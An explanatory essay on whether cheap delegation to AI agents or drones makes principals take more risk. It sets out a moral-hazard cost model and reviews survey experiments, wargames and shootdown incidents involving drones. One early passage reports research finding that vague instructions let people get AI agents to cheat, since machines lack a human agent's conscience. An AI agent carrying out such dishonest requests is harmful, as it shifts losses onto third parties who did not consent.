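# Does cheaper delegation to AI make principals more willing to take risky actions?

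## How could cheaper delegation change the risks people take?

Delegation means giving someone else a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Homeowners delegate to estate agents, shareholders to managers, and governments to armies. Economists and lawyers call the person, firm or state that decides on the action, and on whose behalf it happens, the *principal*. The *agent* is the person or machine that carries it out. Under Michael Jensen and William Meckling's standard 1976 definition, restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the principal hires the agent by contract to do some work and hands over some of the decisions. Jensen and Meckling had managers and shareholders in mind, but their definition applies to software with few changes.

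An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an overview of how such systems might change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give the example of an economist researching a subject. Instead of choosing each query and reading each result in an ordinary search engine, the economist can type a request into an agent such as Google's Deep Research, which runs the searches, evaluates what it finds and returns a finished report. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents, includes only those that can work from a broad objective and reliably use outside tools at least three times on their own. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reports that law firms already use AI agents to check documents before a deal, and software teams use them to fix bugs.

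As agents become cheaper, people can act through them when they would once have done nothing. They held back partly because of inconvenience, and partly because of danger, guilt or the prospect of paying for the damage. Critics of armed drones raised an early version of this worry, which Ord (2014) examines in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*. They argued that a weapon that keeps pilots out of danger gives the countries that own it less reason to avoid war, so those countries will go to war more often.

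### Moral hazard, and whom it usually concerns

One way cheaper delegation could increase risk-taking is through *moral hazard*, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the harm if things go wrong. The term comes from insurance, and *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) explains how it works there. A homeowner without insurance pays for precautions against fire and gets their whole benefit, so has every reason to take the right amount. An insured homeowner still pays for each precaution, but part of the benefit goes to the insurer, so the homeowner takes too few. Insurers can require some precautions in the policy, such as a certain number of fire extinguishers, but not others, such as how closely a driver watches the road.

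None of this requires bad character. Writing about medical insurance in 1968, Mark Pauly called insured patients' extra use of care a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior" (quoted by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute). According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory, such behavior requires a conflict of interests and conduct that the other side cannot fully observe. Both conditions hold between employer and employee. An employee on a fixed salary may slack, and the employer, who sees only an imperfect measure of the work, cannot tell effort from luck.

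Most economic writing about AI delegation follows that textbook case, in which the principal suffers from the agent's hidden conduct. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* describes a severe moral hazard when the bill depends on an AI agent's computational effort, because the customer sees only the final output. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can still lead them away from what the principal wanted.

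Cheaper delegation raises a different problem, in which the principal is protected from the consequences of the agent's actions. Even when the agent does exactly what the principal wants, third parties may be harmed. Lawyers have long taken these third parties into account. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) considers what would happen if the rules favoured principals in every respect. Principals could then keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, imposing the costs on others.

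Whether this counts as moral hazard depends partly on the definition. Parra and Winter reserve the term for people who have a contract with each other. A factory that pollutes a river upstream of a city has no contract with the people who drink the water, so economists would normally call the harm an externality, meaning that it falls on outsiders. But Parra and Winter call this boundary "tenuous", because law and social norms can be seen as a contract among all members of a society. For delegation, the wider sense that includes harm to outsiders is the useful one, since a principal's incentive to take risks is the same whether the loser is an insurer or a passer-by. *Externalised harm* is the part of the expected harm that falls on people other than the principal.

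### Four costs that delegation can lower

Cheaper delegation most obviously saves effort and money. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to replace some human intermediaries, such as brokers, and, perhaps more importantly, to lead people to attempt things they would never have tried otherwise. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once, or keep trying after repeated failures, with little extra effort or money, so more things become "worth doing".

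The need to check an agent's work limits how far the cost of delegation falls. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-consequence tasks in critical fields, monitoring an AI agent may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. A principal can skip the checking, but this adds risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that giving an agent wider powers to act reduces the principal's reviewing but increases the number of actions that can go wrong. A larger expected harm may therefore offset part of the saving in effort, and a principal who bears little of that harm will be tempted to check too little.

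Delegation can also remove physical danger, since a crew that stays at home cannot die in a crash abroad. States have reason to avoid actions that could kill their own soldiers, both because those lives matter and because voters hold leaders responsible for the deaths. Using machines in the soldiers' place removes that reason.

Another restraint is *moral cost*, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as having done wrong. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) adds a moral term to the wealth term in the standard economic model of choice. In this model, an action's moral cost rises with the harm it does to others, the strength of the social norm against it, and how closely other people are watching. For instance, people disapprove of shoplifting but forgive it far more readily than embezzling millions.

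Delegation might ease this discomfort in more than one way. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, argue that a vague instruction to a machine lets a principal get it to cheat without explicitly asking. They add that a human agent may refuse to cheat out of conscience, whereas a machine has no conscience to deter it. A dishonest principal whose agent refuses must find or pay someone more willing, so a compliant machine saves effort as well as embarrassment.

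The last factor is the share of the harm that the principal must pay for. It depends on whether victims can identify who was responsible, what courts decide, and whether the principal has the money to pay. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the founding principle of agency law, that people who choose to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. If courts held firmly to this principle, delegation would leave the principal's share about the same.

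### A decision rule

A small model shows how these costs interact. Let B be the principal's expected gain from an action, k the effort and money it takes, and m the moral cost. Let L be the total expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability, and let s be the share of L that falls on the principal, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Danger to the principal's own people belongs in this share. The principal acts when

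B > k + m + sL

while society as a whole gains only when

B > k + L.

The condition for society deliberately leaves out m, because otherwise a machine that only made a fraudster feel less guilty would count as a social improvement. The model assumes that the principal estimates B and L correctly and cares only about average outcomes. When B is money taken from someone else, as in fraud, L must include the victim's loss.

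Suppose a firm is considering a pushy sales campaign that would bring in 100. The campaign would take 30 in staff time and cause the managers some unease, which they would pay 10 to avoid. It has a 1% chance of misleading customers badly enough to do 20,000 of damage, so the expected harm, L, is 200, and the firm expects to pay for 40% of that. Its total cost is 30 + 10 + 80 = 120, which is more than 100, so the firm holds back. If an AI agent cuts the staff time to 5, the total falls to 95 and the firm goes ahead. Society then gains 100 but loses 5 in effort and 200 in expected harm, a net loss of 105.

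In a contrasting case, a shopkeeper is thinking of opening an online shop. The gain would again be 100. Setting it up would take 45, and the expected loss if the venture fails is 60. The shopkeeper would bear all of that loss and has nothing to feel guilty about. The total of 105 exceeds the gain, so the shopkeeper doesn't open the shop. An agent that cuts the work to 5 brings the total down to 65. The shopkeeper then opens the shop, and society is better off by 35.

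| Case (B = 100) | k | Principal's cost, k + m + sL | Society's cost, k + L | Does the principal act? | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales campaign, before AI | 30 | 120 | 230 | No | 0 |
| Sales campaign, with AI | 5 | 95 | 205 | Yes | −105 |
| Online shop, before AI | 45 | 105 | 105 | No | 0 |
| Online shop, with AI | 5 | 65 | 65 | Yes | +35 |

The campaign is as dangerous as it was before the agent arrived, because L, s and m are unchanged. If the firm had run it without the agent, society would have lost 130, which is more than it loses now. The agent does damage because the firm now runs a campaign it would otherwise have skipped. Liability and conscience together came to 90, too little to stop a project worth 100, and the firm had held back only because organising the campaign was also tedious.

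Subtracting the principal's cost from society's leaves a gap of (1 − s)L − m, the externalised harm minus the moral cost. In the sales campaign it is 120 − 10 = 110. The effort k cancels out, so cheaper effort lowers both costs equally and doesn't change the gap. Where s equals 1, as it does for the shopkeeper, the principal's cost is at least as large as society's, so any action worth taking for the principal is also worth taking for society. Cheaper effort then leads to more actions without moral hazard, and all the additional ones are improvements. Cheaper effort can do harm only where s is below 1 and the moral cost is less than the harm that others bear.

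Moral unease thus works as a rough substitute for liability. If the managers' unease had weighed on them as much as a loss of 120, the firm would have evaluated the campaign exactly as society should. A machine that reduces this unease matters most when victims are unlikely to be compensated, and hardly at all when the principal pays for the harm in full.

### Removing a danger and shifting it

The rule also distinguishes between two changes that look the same to the principal. Suppose an operation exposes the principal's own people to an expected harm of 50 and bystanders to another 50, so L is 100 and s is one half. If a machine replaces the principal's people and nobody else is put at risk in their place, the expected harm the principal bears falls by 50, and L falls to 50, all of it on bystanders. If the principal instead gives the same dangerous work to a contractor whose workers have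 no insurance and no claim against anyone, the expected harm the principal bears again falls by 50, but L stays at 100 because the contractor's workers now face the danger. The externalised harm doubles from 50 to 100.

In both versions the principal will undertake more operations, and each additional one puts bystanders at risk. But removing the danger also protects the people who used to do the work. Ord compares this to battlefield medicine. Ambulances and blood transfusions save soldiers' lives, and by making war less deadly they have probably made countries somewhat more willing to enter one. He thinks the effect is real for both medicine and drones, and that people look for it only when a technology already seems sinister. He also allows that some additional wars might be good, such as an intervention to stop the genocide in Rwanda.

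In Ord's account, conscription has the opposite effect because it spreads the danger across all social classes and to the children of politicians. In the terms of the rule, it raises the share of the harm that falls on the people who decide.

### How many principals were close to acting

The total effect depends on how many principals were near the threshold, so it can't be calculated from the costs alone. Suppose many firms are considering the same sales campaign, with the same costs but different gains. When k falls from 30 to 5, the threshold for acting falls from 120 to 95. Firms that stood to gain more than 120 would have acted anyway, and each now saves 25 in effort. Firms that stood to gain less than 95 still do nothing. Those in between start acting, and if their gains are spread evenly over the range, they cause an average net social harm of 97.5 each. On these numbers, cheaper delegation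 is bad on balance if there is more than about one newcomer for every four firms that were already acting, and a mild improvement if there are hardly any newcomers.

Economists measure this sort of responsiveness with an elasticity, the percentage change in how often people do something divided by the percentage change in its cost. Ord suggests looking for the elasticity of going to war, and notes that such values typically lie between zero and one. At an elasticity of 0.5, a technology that made war 20% cheaper would lead to about 10% more wars. He doesn't estimate the true figure, and without an estimate we can't say how many more wars there would be, even if a lower cost does lead to more.

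### More actions, riskier actions, excessive risk

"Taking more risk" can mean doing a dangerous thing more often or doing it more dangerously. The economics of accidents has kept these apart for decades. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes a person's level of activity, such as how often to drive, from the level of care, such as how fast. He writes the social value of an activity as

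b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

where z is the number of times the person engages in it, b(z) the total benefit, x the cost of care each time, p(x) the probability of an accident given that care, and h the harm an accident does.

Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they choose both the right level of care and the right number of trips. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay only if they were careless, so they take proper care but drive too much, because they owe nothing for the accidents that still happen. Suppose proper care costs 10 a trip and leaves an expected harm of 5. Drivers will make every trip worth more than 10 to them, although society gains only from trips worth more than 15.

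Shavell's distinction helps predict the effect of each cost. A principal who bears only part of the harm weighs the full cost of care against a fraction of its benefit, and so takes too little care. A fall in s should therefore make actions both more frequent and individually more dangerous. A fall in k should make actions more frequent without changing the care taken in each, unless the saving comes from reduced supervision, which is itself a form of care.

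The average can still shift, because a lower k changes which actions get through. For a gain of 100, the firm in the example would have tolerated an expected harm of up to 150 at the old price, and tolerates up to 212.5 at the new one. Projects that were too dangerous to justify the effort now go ahead, even though nobody has become more reckless. But a lower k also lets through many trivial errands with almost no risk, which pulls the average down. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

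Three claims about cheaper delegation therefore need separate evidence.

- *More actions.* Principals act more often when they can delegate cheaply.
- *Riskier actions.* Each action that they take carries more expected harm.
- *Excessive risk.* The additional actions, or the additional danger in each, cost society more than they bring in.

The claim about numbers looks the easiest to support, but a raw count of agents' actions will overstate the effect, because some of those actions replace things the principal would have done anyway. Ord insists on comparing drone strikes with what they replace, since a strike may well spare civilians if it replaces a bombing raid but may endanger them if it replaces a ground operation.

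A larger number of actions can also do harm even if no single action is riskier. Shahidi and colleagues point out that one more tailored cover letter takes an employer only a few minutes to read, but when AI makes such letters almost free to produce, employers may receive so many that they find it harder to pick out the right candidate. Köbis and colleagues similarly argue that even if people asked for no more cheating from machines than from human helpers, total cheating would rise because delegation had become more common. They also note that machine delegation may leave more evidence, which could counter this increase. In the rule, better evidence would raise s.

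A researcher can test whether delegation makes actions riskier by giving people the same choice with and without an agent and comparing what they choose. This experiment fixes the number of choices, so it cannot show how many people would have acted in the first place. Showing that the risk is excessive is harder than measuring either, because it requires estimates of the benefit and of the harm to third parties. For example, a trader who takes bolder positions through an algorithm is taking riskier actions, but imposes no excessive risk on anyone if only the trader's own money is at stake and the trader understands the odds.

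## Does removing soldiers from danger raise public support for using force?

Voters can restrain a democratic leader who is considering a war, and they do so partly because they don't want their own soldiers to die. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps argue that armed drones weaken this restraint. Walsh and Schulzke (2015) set out the argument and test part of it in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a study for the US Army War College.

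Kaag and Kreps argue that voters' desire for protection from the harms of war gives politicians a reason to buy weapons that keep soldiers out of danger, even though it may also make them more peaceful. In their account, a president who uses drones can look strong on defence without losing soldiers, while a politician who refuses to use them risks losing office. Leaders therefore rely increasingly on drones, and eventually they may no longer need, politically, "to obtain popular permission to go to war". Kaag and Kreps call this a moral hazard because drones shield Americans from the risks of targeted killing, while people abroad still face them.

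In the decision rule, sparing a country's own soldiers lowers the expected harm that the principal bears, so a leader will act for a smaller gain. P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, had earlier pointed out that danger to soldiers was among the few restraints left in the United States, which had already given up most of the other things that make a population notice a war. It had no draft, war taxes or war bonds, and by his account Congress last formally declared war in 1941.

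Kaag and Kreps also argue, in a *New York Times* essay quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As drones grown more precise their targets become increasingly vague*, that accurate weapons may make officials careless about choosing targets. A missile can hit one particular car, but terms such as "enemy combatant" leave it unclear whose car it should hit. Such carelessness would make individual actions riskier, whereas the argument about consent implies that there would be more of them.

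### Casualty aversion

*Casualty aversion* is a public's reluctance to support military action that may kill its own soldiers. The usual examples are the wars in Vietnam and Somalia. Opposition in the United States grew after deadly battles, and the government eventually withdrew, although its forces were much stronger than the enemy's. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies finding that citizens of democracies turned against wars with heavy losses and against the leaders responsible for them.

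Other researchers doubt that the public's aversion to casualties is so simple. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that Americans tolerate many deaths in a war they expect to win, and that this expectation matters more than the losses. Charles Hyde, writing for the Naval War College, called this aversion a myth but found strong evidence that policymakers and senior officers believe in it.

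Ordinary opinion polls can't settle the dispute because they record which option people prefer without isolating the reason. In September 2014, during the debate over how to respond to the Islamic State, a large majority of Americans favoured air strikes and far fewer favoured ground troops, as casualty aversion would predict. But sending military advisers to Iraq was almost as popular as air strikes, even though advisers may end up close to the fighting. People may have thought the advisers would be safe, or that they would help win the war. Walsh and Schulzke therefore turned to experiments.

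### The case for making some wars easier

The writer Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu accept that drones lower the threshold for war and welcome this, writing that "the bug is in fact a feature". Stopping a massacre abroad brings the rescuing country little material benefit, so its voters are unlikely to accept many deaths among its soldiers. Drone Wars UK's *Killing by Remote Control* (2013), a critical review of the volume containing their chapter, highlights their claim that the wars states avoid are the ones they most ought to fight. If drones prevent those deaths, states may be willing to fight these wars.

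Beauchamp and Savulescu also expect drones to make fighting more restrained. Soldiers in danger sometimes have to shoot first to protect themselves, but drone operators don't, so commanders can forbid a strike whenever civilians are too close without endangering their own side. On this view, reducing the risk to soldiers leads to more military action, but each action is less dangerous to bystanders and the additional actions do more good than harm.

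Both camps assume that voters will support a war more readily if it puts none of their own soldiers at risk.

### Twelve versions of a news story

Walsh and Schulzke tested that assumption in January 2015. They paid 3,784 Americans 40 cents each on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to read a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen and rate the plan on a four-point scale from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve".

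The story had twelve versions, one for each combination of three kinds of attack and four objectives. Each person read one randomly assigned version, and about 300 people read each. The drone versions stated that no American personnel would be at risk. The versions with piloted aircraft mentioned that the targets probably had no weapons that could hit the planes, and those with ground troops did not describe the danger.

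For every objective, readers supported drones more than ground troops. The difference was about as large as the gap between men's and women's support, which earlier research had found to be consistent but not overwhelming. Average support always fell between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove". Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

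*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) gives a fuller analysis of the twelve-story design, which allows a comparison by objective.

| Objective of the attack | Piloted aircraft compared with drones | Ground troops compared with drones |
|---|---|---|
| Kill al Qaeda leaders who are planning attacks on the US | No clear difference | Less support, by about half as much as in the other rows |
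| Stop Yemen from firing on oil tankers | Less support | Approval lower by 15 to 20 percentage points |
| Protect a friendly government from rebels | Less support | Approval lower by 15 to 20 percentage points |
| Stop an army from killing ethnic minorities | No difference | Approval lower by 15 to 20 percentage points |

Walsh and Schulzke describe the effect of drones as modest, but a gap of 15 to 20 points could decide whether a majority supports an operation. If 40% of voters would support sending troops, a majority would support the same operation with drones, though the gap would be too small if support for sending troops were only 25%. As with the firms considering a sales campaign, the overall effect depends on how many cases are near the threshold.

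The purpose of the attack mattered at least as much as the weapon. Readers supported a ground assault on al Qaeda more than they supported drone strikes for any of the other three purposes. They also rated terrorism as the most important of the four problems.

The humanitarian stories are the most direct test of Beauchamp and Savulescu's argument. In the 2015 report, readers of these stories preferred piloted aircraft to drones. This counts against the argument, because if fear for soldiers were the main obstacle to humanitarian wars, the weapon safest for soldiers should have been the most popular. In the later analysis, drones tied with piloted aircraft and were clearly more popular than ground troops, which weakens the objection. Drones might therefore help win public consent for a rescue that would otherwise need ground troops, but not for one that piloted aircraft could carry out. Support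 for humanitarian attacks was low whatever the weapon, so the danger to soldiers can't be the only thing holding voters back.

### Why readers preferred drones

Mechanical Turk respondents tend to be younger and more liberal than Americans in general, so for their book Walsh and Schulzke gave the al Qaeda story both to a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults and to another 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk. In the representative sample, readers of the ground-troops version had 28% lower odds of giving the plan the strongest support than readers of the drone version. The difference was only marginally significant until the analysis controlled for factors such as age and party. Neither sample clearly preferred drones to piloted aircraft, perhaps because Americans have lost so few pilots in recent wars that flying already seems safe.

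Participants in Walsh and Schulzke's representative sample expected ground troops to suffer more casualties than drone operators or aircrews, but they expected no difference in how often the three kinds of attack would succeed or kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke infer that people prefer drones mainly because they protect soldiers. This inference is weakened by the fact that the stories had told participants that drones put nobody at risk. However, a separate experiment in the book left out such statements, and drones still received more support than troops. *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation based on a series of similar experiments, also reports that participants saw drones as less risky than ground forces and were more willing to support military action with them.

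### Do drones make people ignore peaceful alternatives?

Moral hazard predicts that people will support attacks that aren't worth making, not only that they will prefer one weapon over another. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about Iraqi troops defending an important bridge against militants. The United States planned to help with drones, piloted aircraft or ground forces. Half the readers learned that alternatives to an American attack, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were likely to work, and the other half learned that they were unlikely to.

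Walsh and Schulzke found that people who read about an attack were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to support it when there were good alternatives, whichever weapon it involved. They conclude that drones don't create a moral hazard among the public, because a moral hazard would have made people who read about drones indifferent to how good the alternatives were.

This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A person who takes more risk when force endangers fewer soldiers can still care about other things. In the decision rule, a good alternative reduces the gain from attacking and a drone reduces the danger to soldiers, so a sensible person would respond to both. Walsh and Schulzke therefore rejected only an extreme version of moral hazard.

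A milder version of the moral hazard hypothesis would predict that good alternatives reduce support for drone strikes less than they reduce support for ground attacks. The estimated reductions fit that prediction, at 0.67 for drones and 0.79 for troops on the statistical model's scale. But each has a standard error of about 0.20, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With fewer than 400 readers for each weapon, the experiment was too small to detect a moderate moral hazard.

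### What the choice of weapon tells a reader

McDonald and Walsh (2020), one of whom had helped produce these findings, raise the most serious challenge to them in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*. They point out that leaders don't choose weapons at random and may send drones where soldiers on the ground would be in unusual danger. Someone who reads that the government has chosen drones may therefore imagine a different conflict from someone who reads that it has chosen paratroopers.

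Readers of the drone story may imagine a well-armed enemy who would kill any soldiers sent against him. They may think such an enemy more worth attacking, and support the strike for that reason. The experimenter, who changed only one word, can't tell whether readers responded to the use of drones or to what they inferred about the enemy. The experiment would then lack what survey researchers call *information equivalence*, which requires that the versions of a story differ in readers' minds only in the feature under study. In principle the bias could also make the effect of drones look smaller, since a government that sends paratroopers might seem confident that they will be safe. McDonald and Walsh argue that earlier studies had overstated the effect.

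Three new experiments repeated Walsh and Schulzke's design with one change. Participants read that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. The weather is unrelated to how dangerous the enemy is or how much the government cares about the mission, so the drone and troop groups had reason to imagine the same conflict. Support for the attack did not differ between the two groups.

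The weather version also comes closer to testing Kaag and Kreps's worry that drones allow a leader to fight a war for which voters would have refused to send soldiers. That worry is about two ways of fighting the same war. If drone strikes get more support only because people imagine a different war, drones have not weakened the public's restraint on leaders.

The three experiments could have missed a small effect, and readers who were thinking about the weather may have paid less attention to the soldiers. But nobody appears to have published a reply that finds the original effect again. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, lists McDonald and Walsh's paper as the only recorded attempt to replicate the book and gives the outcome as "failed". The entry relies on the paper's abstract, so it adds no independent judgement.

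The same difficulty affects any study that compares delegated with direct action. Participants who read that a manager gave a task to an AI agent may assume that the task was routine, or that the manager wanted distance from it. Their opinion of the manager may then reflect that assumption rather than the delegation itself. Records of real behaviour have a similar problem, because the tasks people choose to delegate are likely to differ from the ones they keep. Researchers can address both problems by letting something irrelevant, such as a coin toss or the weather, decide whether the principal delegates, and by making sure participants know this.

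### Stating the danger outright

Researchers can also isolate the effect of soldiers' safety by keeping the weapon the same and changing only what people are told about the danger. Surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, carried out in 2022 and published in 2025, did this with a version of Walsh and Schulzke's al Qaeda story. Some people read about an attack by their own country's paratroopers and others about a drone strike. A third group read about the same drone strike and were told in one added sentence that it would put none of their country's military personnel at risk.

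Across all three countries, average support on a seven-point scale was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. The difference is statistically significant but very small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. Poland accounted for most of it, and Germany showed no significant difference. The comparison has the weakness McDonald and Walsh identified, because nothing in the story explained why the government had chosen drones or paratroopers.

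The added sentence avoids much of that weakness, since both groups read about drones. People who saw it rated the likelihood of deaths among their own forces at 3.46 on another seven-point scale, compared with 3.99 among those who didn't. But support for the attack barely changed, from 4.00 to 4.06. People may already have thought drones safe enough that further reassurance made little difference.

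Information about other people's safety had a larger effect. Some participants also read that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and their support fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A warning that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists had nearly as large an effect. Walsh and Schulzke found that support in the United States also dropped when a planned attack endangered civilians unnecessarily. People who had been led to expect few civilian deaths also felt more regret when civilians died. Precise weapons may therefore make people regret a strike more if it kills civilians, even though they reduce the danger to the side that launches it.

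In 2016, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) surveyed 259 Americans and 263 Indians through Mechanical Turk for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. It also surveyed 656 people who knew more about military affairs, nearly half of whom had served in the armed forces. CNAS asked respondents whether they would send aircraft into territory disputed between their country and another. It told all of them that the other country had a 50% chance of shooting the aircraft down, but told half that the aircraft were drones and the other half that they had crews.

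All three groups were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Almost 52% of the Americans approved of sending drones. CNAS fixed the odds of losing the aircraft, so people could not infer from the choice of a drone that the airspace was more dangerous. They could still have supposed that a government willing to risk its pilots had more at stake, but that cannot explain the result because it would have raised support for the crewed flights.

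CNAS also asked whether respondents would shoot down a foreign aircraft or retaliate for the loss of their own. Among the Americans, 72% would shoot down a foreign drone over the disputed territory, but only 45% would shoot down an aircraft with a pilot. If the other country shot down one of their piloted aircraft, 64% would retaliate against its next military plane, but only 23% would do so if it shot down one of their drones. The experts gave similar answers. Indians leaned the same way, but the differences were not significant for these two questions, and they were much more willing than the others to retaliate even for a drone.

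Removing the pilot made people more willing to enter a dispute and to fire on an intruder, but less willing to support *escalation*, which means making a confrontation more intense or wider in scope once it has begun. If governments behaved the same way, drones would lead to more incidents, but fewer of them would turn into serious fighting.

The experiments suggest that soldiers' safety can affect public support, but mainly when the alternative would clearly put lives at high risk. In the CNAS survey, any aircraft had an even chance of being shot down, and people asked about drones were clearly more willing to send them than people asked about aircraft with crews. When the danger was already slight, as with American aircraft over Yemen, removing it often added little or no support. The choice between drones and ground troops falls between these extremes. A preference for drones is common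 there, but it disappeared in the experiments that best controlled for what readers infer. On this evidence, drones can help a leader who already has nearly enough support, but the leader still needs public consent.

Surveys of voters may still miss part of the effect that Kaag and Kreps fear. If Hyde is right that leaders overestimate the public's aversion to casualties, a weapon that puts no soldiers at risk could make leaders more willing to use force even if it didn't change voters' opinions.

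## Have drones made leaders use force more often?

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) gives the fullest account of what leaders do once they have a weapon that keeps their own people safe, which surveys of voters can't show. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, argues that drones make military confrontations more frequent but less likely to grow into wider conflicts.

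Lin-Greenberg describes two effects of drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The first, which he calls a moral hazard, is that leaders who think of drones as cheap will send them into disputes they would have left alone if they had needed to send a crew. The second is that when the other side shoots a drone down, the government that sent it has less reason to hit back because it has lost no people. Lin-Greenberg also thinks that drones collect intelligence that can prevent a crisis, and that a drone attack offends the target state's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft.

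One of Lin-Greenberg's examples is Gary Powers, the American pilot whom the Soviet Union shot down and captured in 1960. The incident led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. He believes that if Powers's plane had been a drone, both governments would have kept quiet and the summit would probably have continued.

### Would officers launch more missions?

For his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Lin-Greenberg surveyed 78 American military officers at two Air Force colleges. They read about a rival state that was developing chemical weapons and had threatened its neighbours with them. The United States planned to destroy the weapons factory, and each officer advised whether to go ahead. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned each officer to one of three versions, in which special forces, crewed bombers or drones would carry out the attack.

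In Lin-Greenberg's experiment, 63% of the officers asked about drones would have launched the mission, compared with 31% for bombers and 8% for special forces. Each group had only about 26 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between drones and special forces is far too large to be due to chance. Lin-Greenberg told everyone that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force and that the mission had a moderate likelihood of success. This gave the officers less reason to infer a different enemy from the choice of weapon, a flaw that McDonald and Walsh found in earlier surveys. A third of the officers in the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces in explaining their answers. Members of the public who answered the same yes-or-no question showed no such preference, although a second public sample approved more of drone missions.

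This is fairly direct evidence that drones can lead officers to recommend force they would otherwise have advised against. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because leaders have other ways to attack without risking a crew. One Air Force major who opposed sending a bomber suggested using a drone or a cruise missile instead. If a missile would have worked, taking away the drone would not have prevented the attack.

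Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames in which teams of national security professionals responded to an imaginary crisis. In one scenario, seven teams had to plan a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border, using a crewed plane or a drone with similar sensors. Six teams sent only the drone. One officer asked "why even bother" with the crewed plane. Because every team had to plan a flight, the game shows a preference for drones but doesn't show that drones lead to more flights.

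Four of the seven teams thought the enemy would be more likely to shoot at a drone. The one team that added a crewed plane did so partly for this reason.

### After a shootdown

Another scenario in the same wargames tested how people respond to losing an aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes seven games with 28 players, all with military experience. Each team played American planners who had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander. In this scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage had fallen inside Katunia.

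Lin-Greenberg assigned players at random to one of two versions of the story. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

| Aircraft lost | Teams | Teams that recommended military strikes | Typical recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 0 | Diplomatic protest, threat of sanctions, fighter escorts, a show of force |
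| Crewed plane | 3 | 3 | Strikes on military targets; two teams would also send troops to recover the bodies |

The teams that lost a drone worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft, but thought a strike would be out of proportion. "We are not going to war over a Predator", one team agreed. The teams that lost a crew also tried to limit the danger, and one chose to hit a single missile site from within friendly airspace. Lin-Greenberg found some signs of anger in these teams, but teams in both versions mostly discussed how to deter the next attack and avoid a larger war.

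Seven games are too few for most statistical tests. But if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show how much less often real governments would retaliate when no crew is lost.

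The two versions of the story also differed in whether anyone died. To separate the effect of a death from the effect of the aircraft type, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 military officers about a similar incident and varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued. An attack on a person seems to count as more serious than an attack on a machine, even if the person survives.

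Neither test involved elected leaders or officers from other countries, and the wargames had no opposing team that could react. A government that rarely retaliates for lost drones may also encourage its opponent to shoot them down, because doing so carries little risk. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in a further wargame were more willing to do this. Two researchers at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, also warned in 2018 that "the threshold to use force is lowered on both sides" (quoted by ExecutiveGov).

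### Turkey, Russia and Iran

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia publicly denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions.

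The two incidents involved the same countries only weeks apart, which rules out many other explanations for the difference, but not all. The jet was the second loss in a row, and Russia might have reacted more strongly to a second loss of any kind. Russia could also pretend that the drone wasn't Russian, which is much harder when there is a pilot. Lin-Greenberg counts this deniability as one of the ways drones limit escalation, so it supports his theory, but it suggests that losing a drone with an obvious owner might provoke a stronger response.

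In June 2019, Iran shot down a Navy drone that the United States could not deny owning. The drone had cost $130 million, far more than most crewed reconnaissance planes. President Trump said that having nobody on board made a "big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. The absence of a crew apparently mattered much more than the drone's price.

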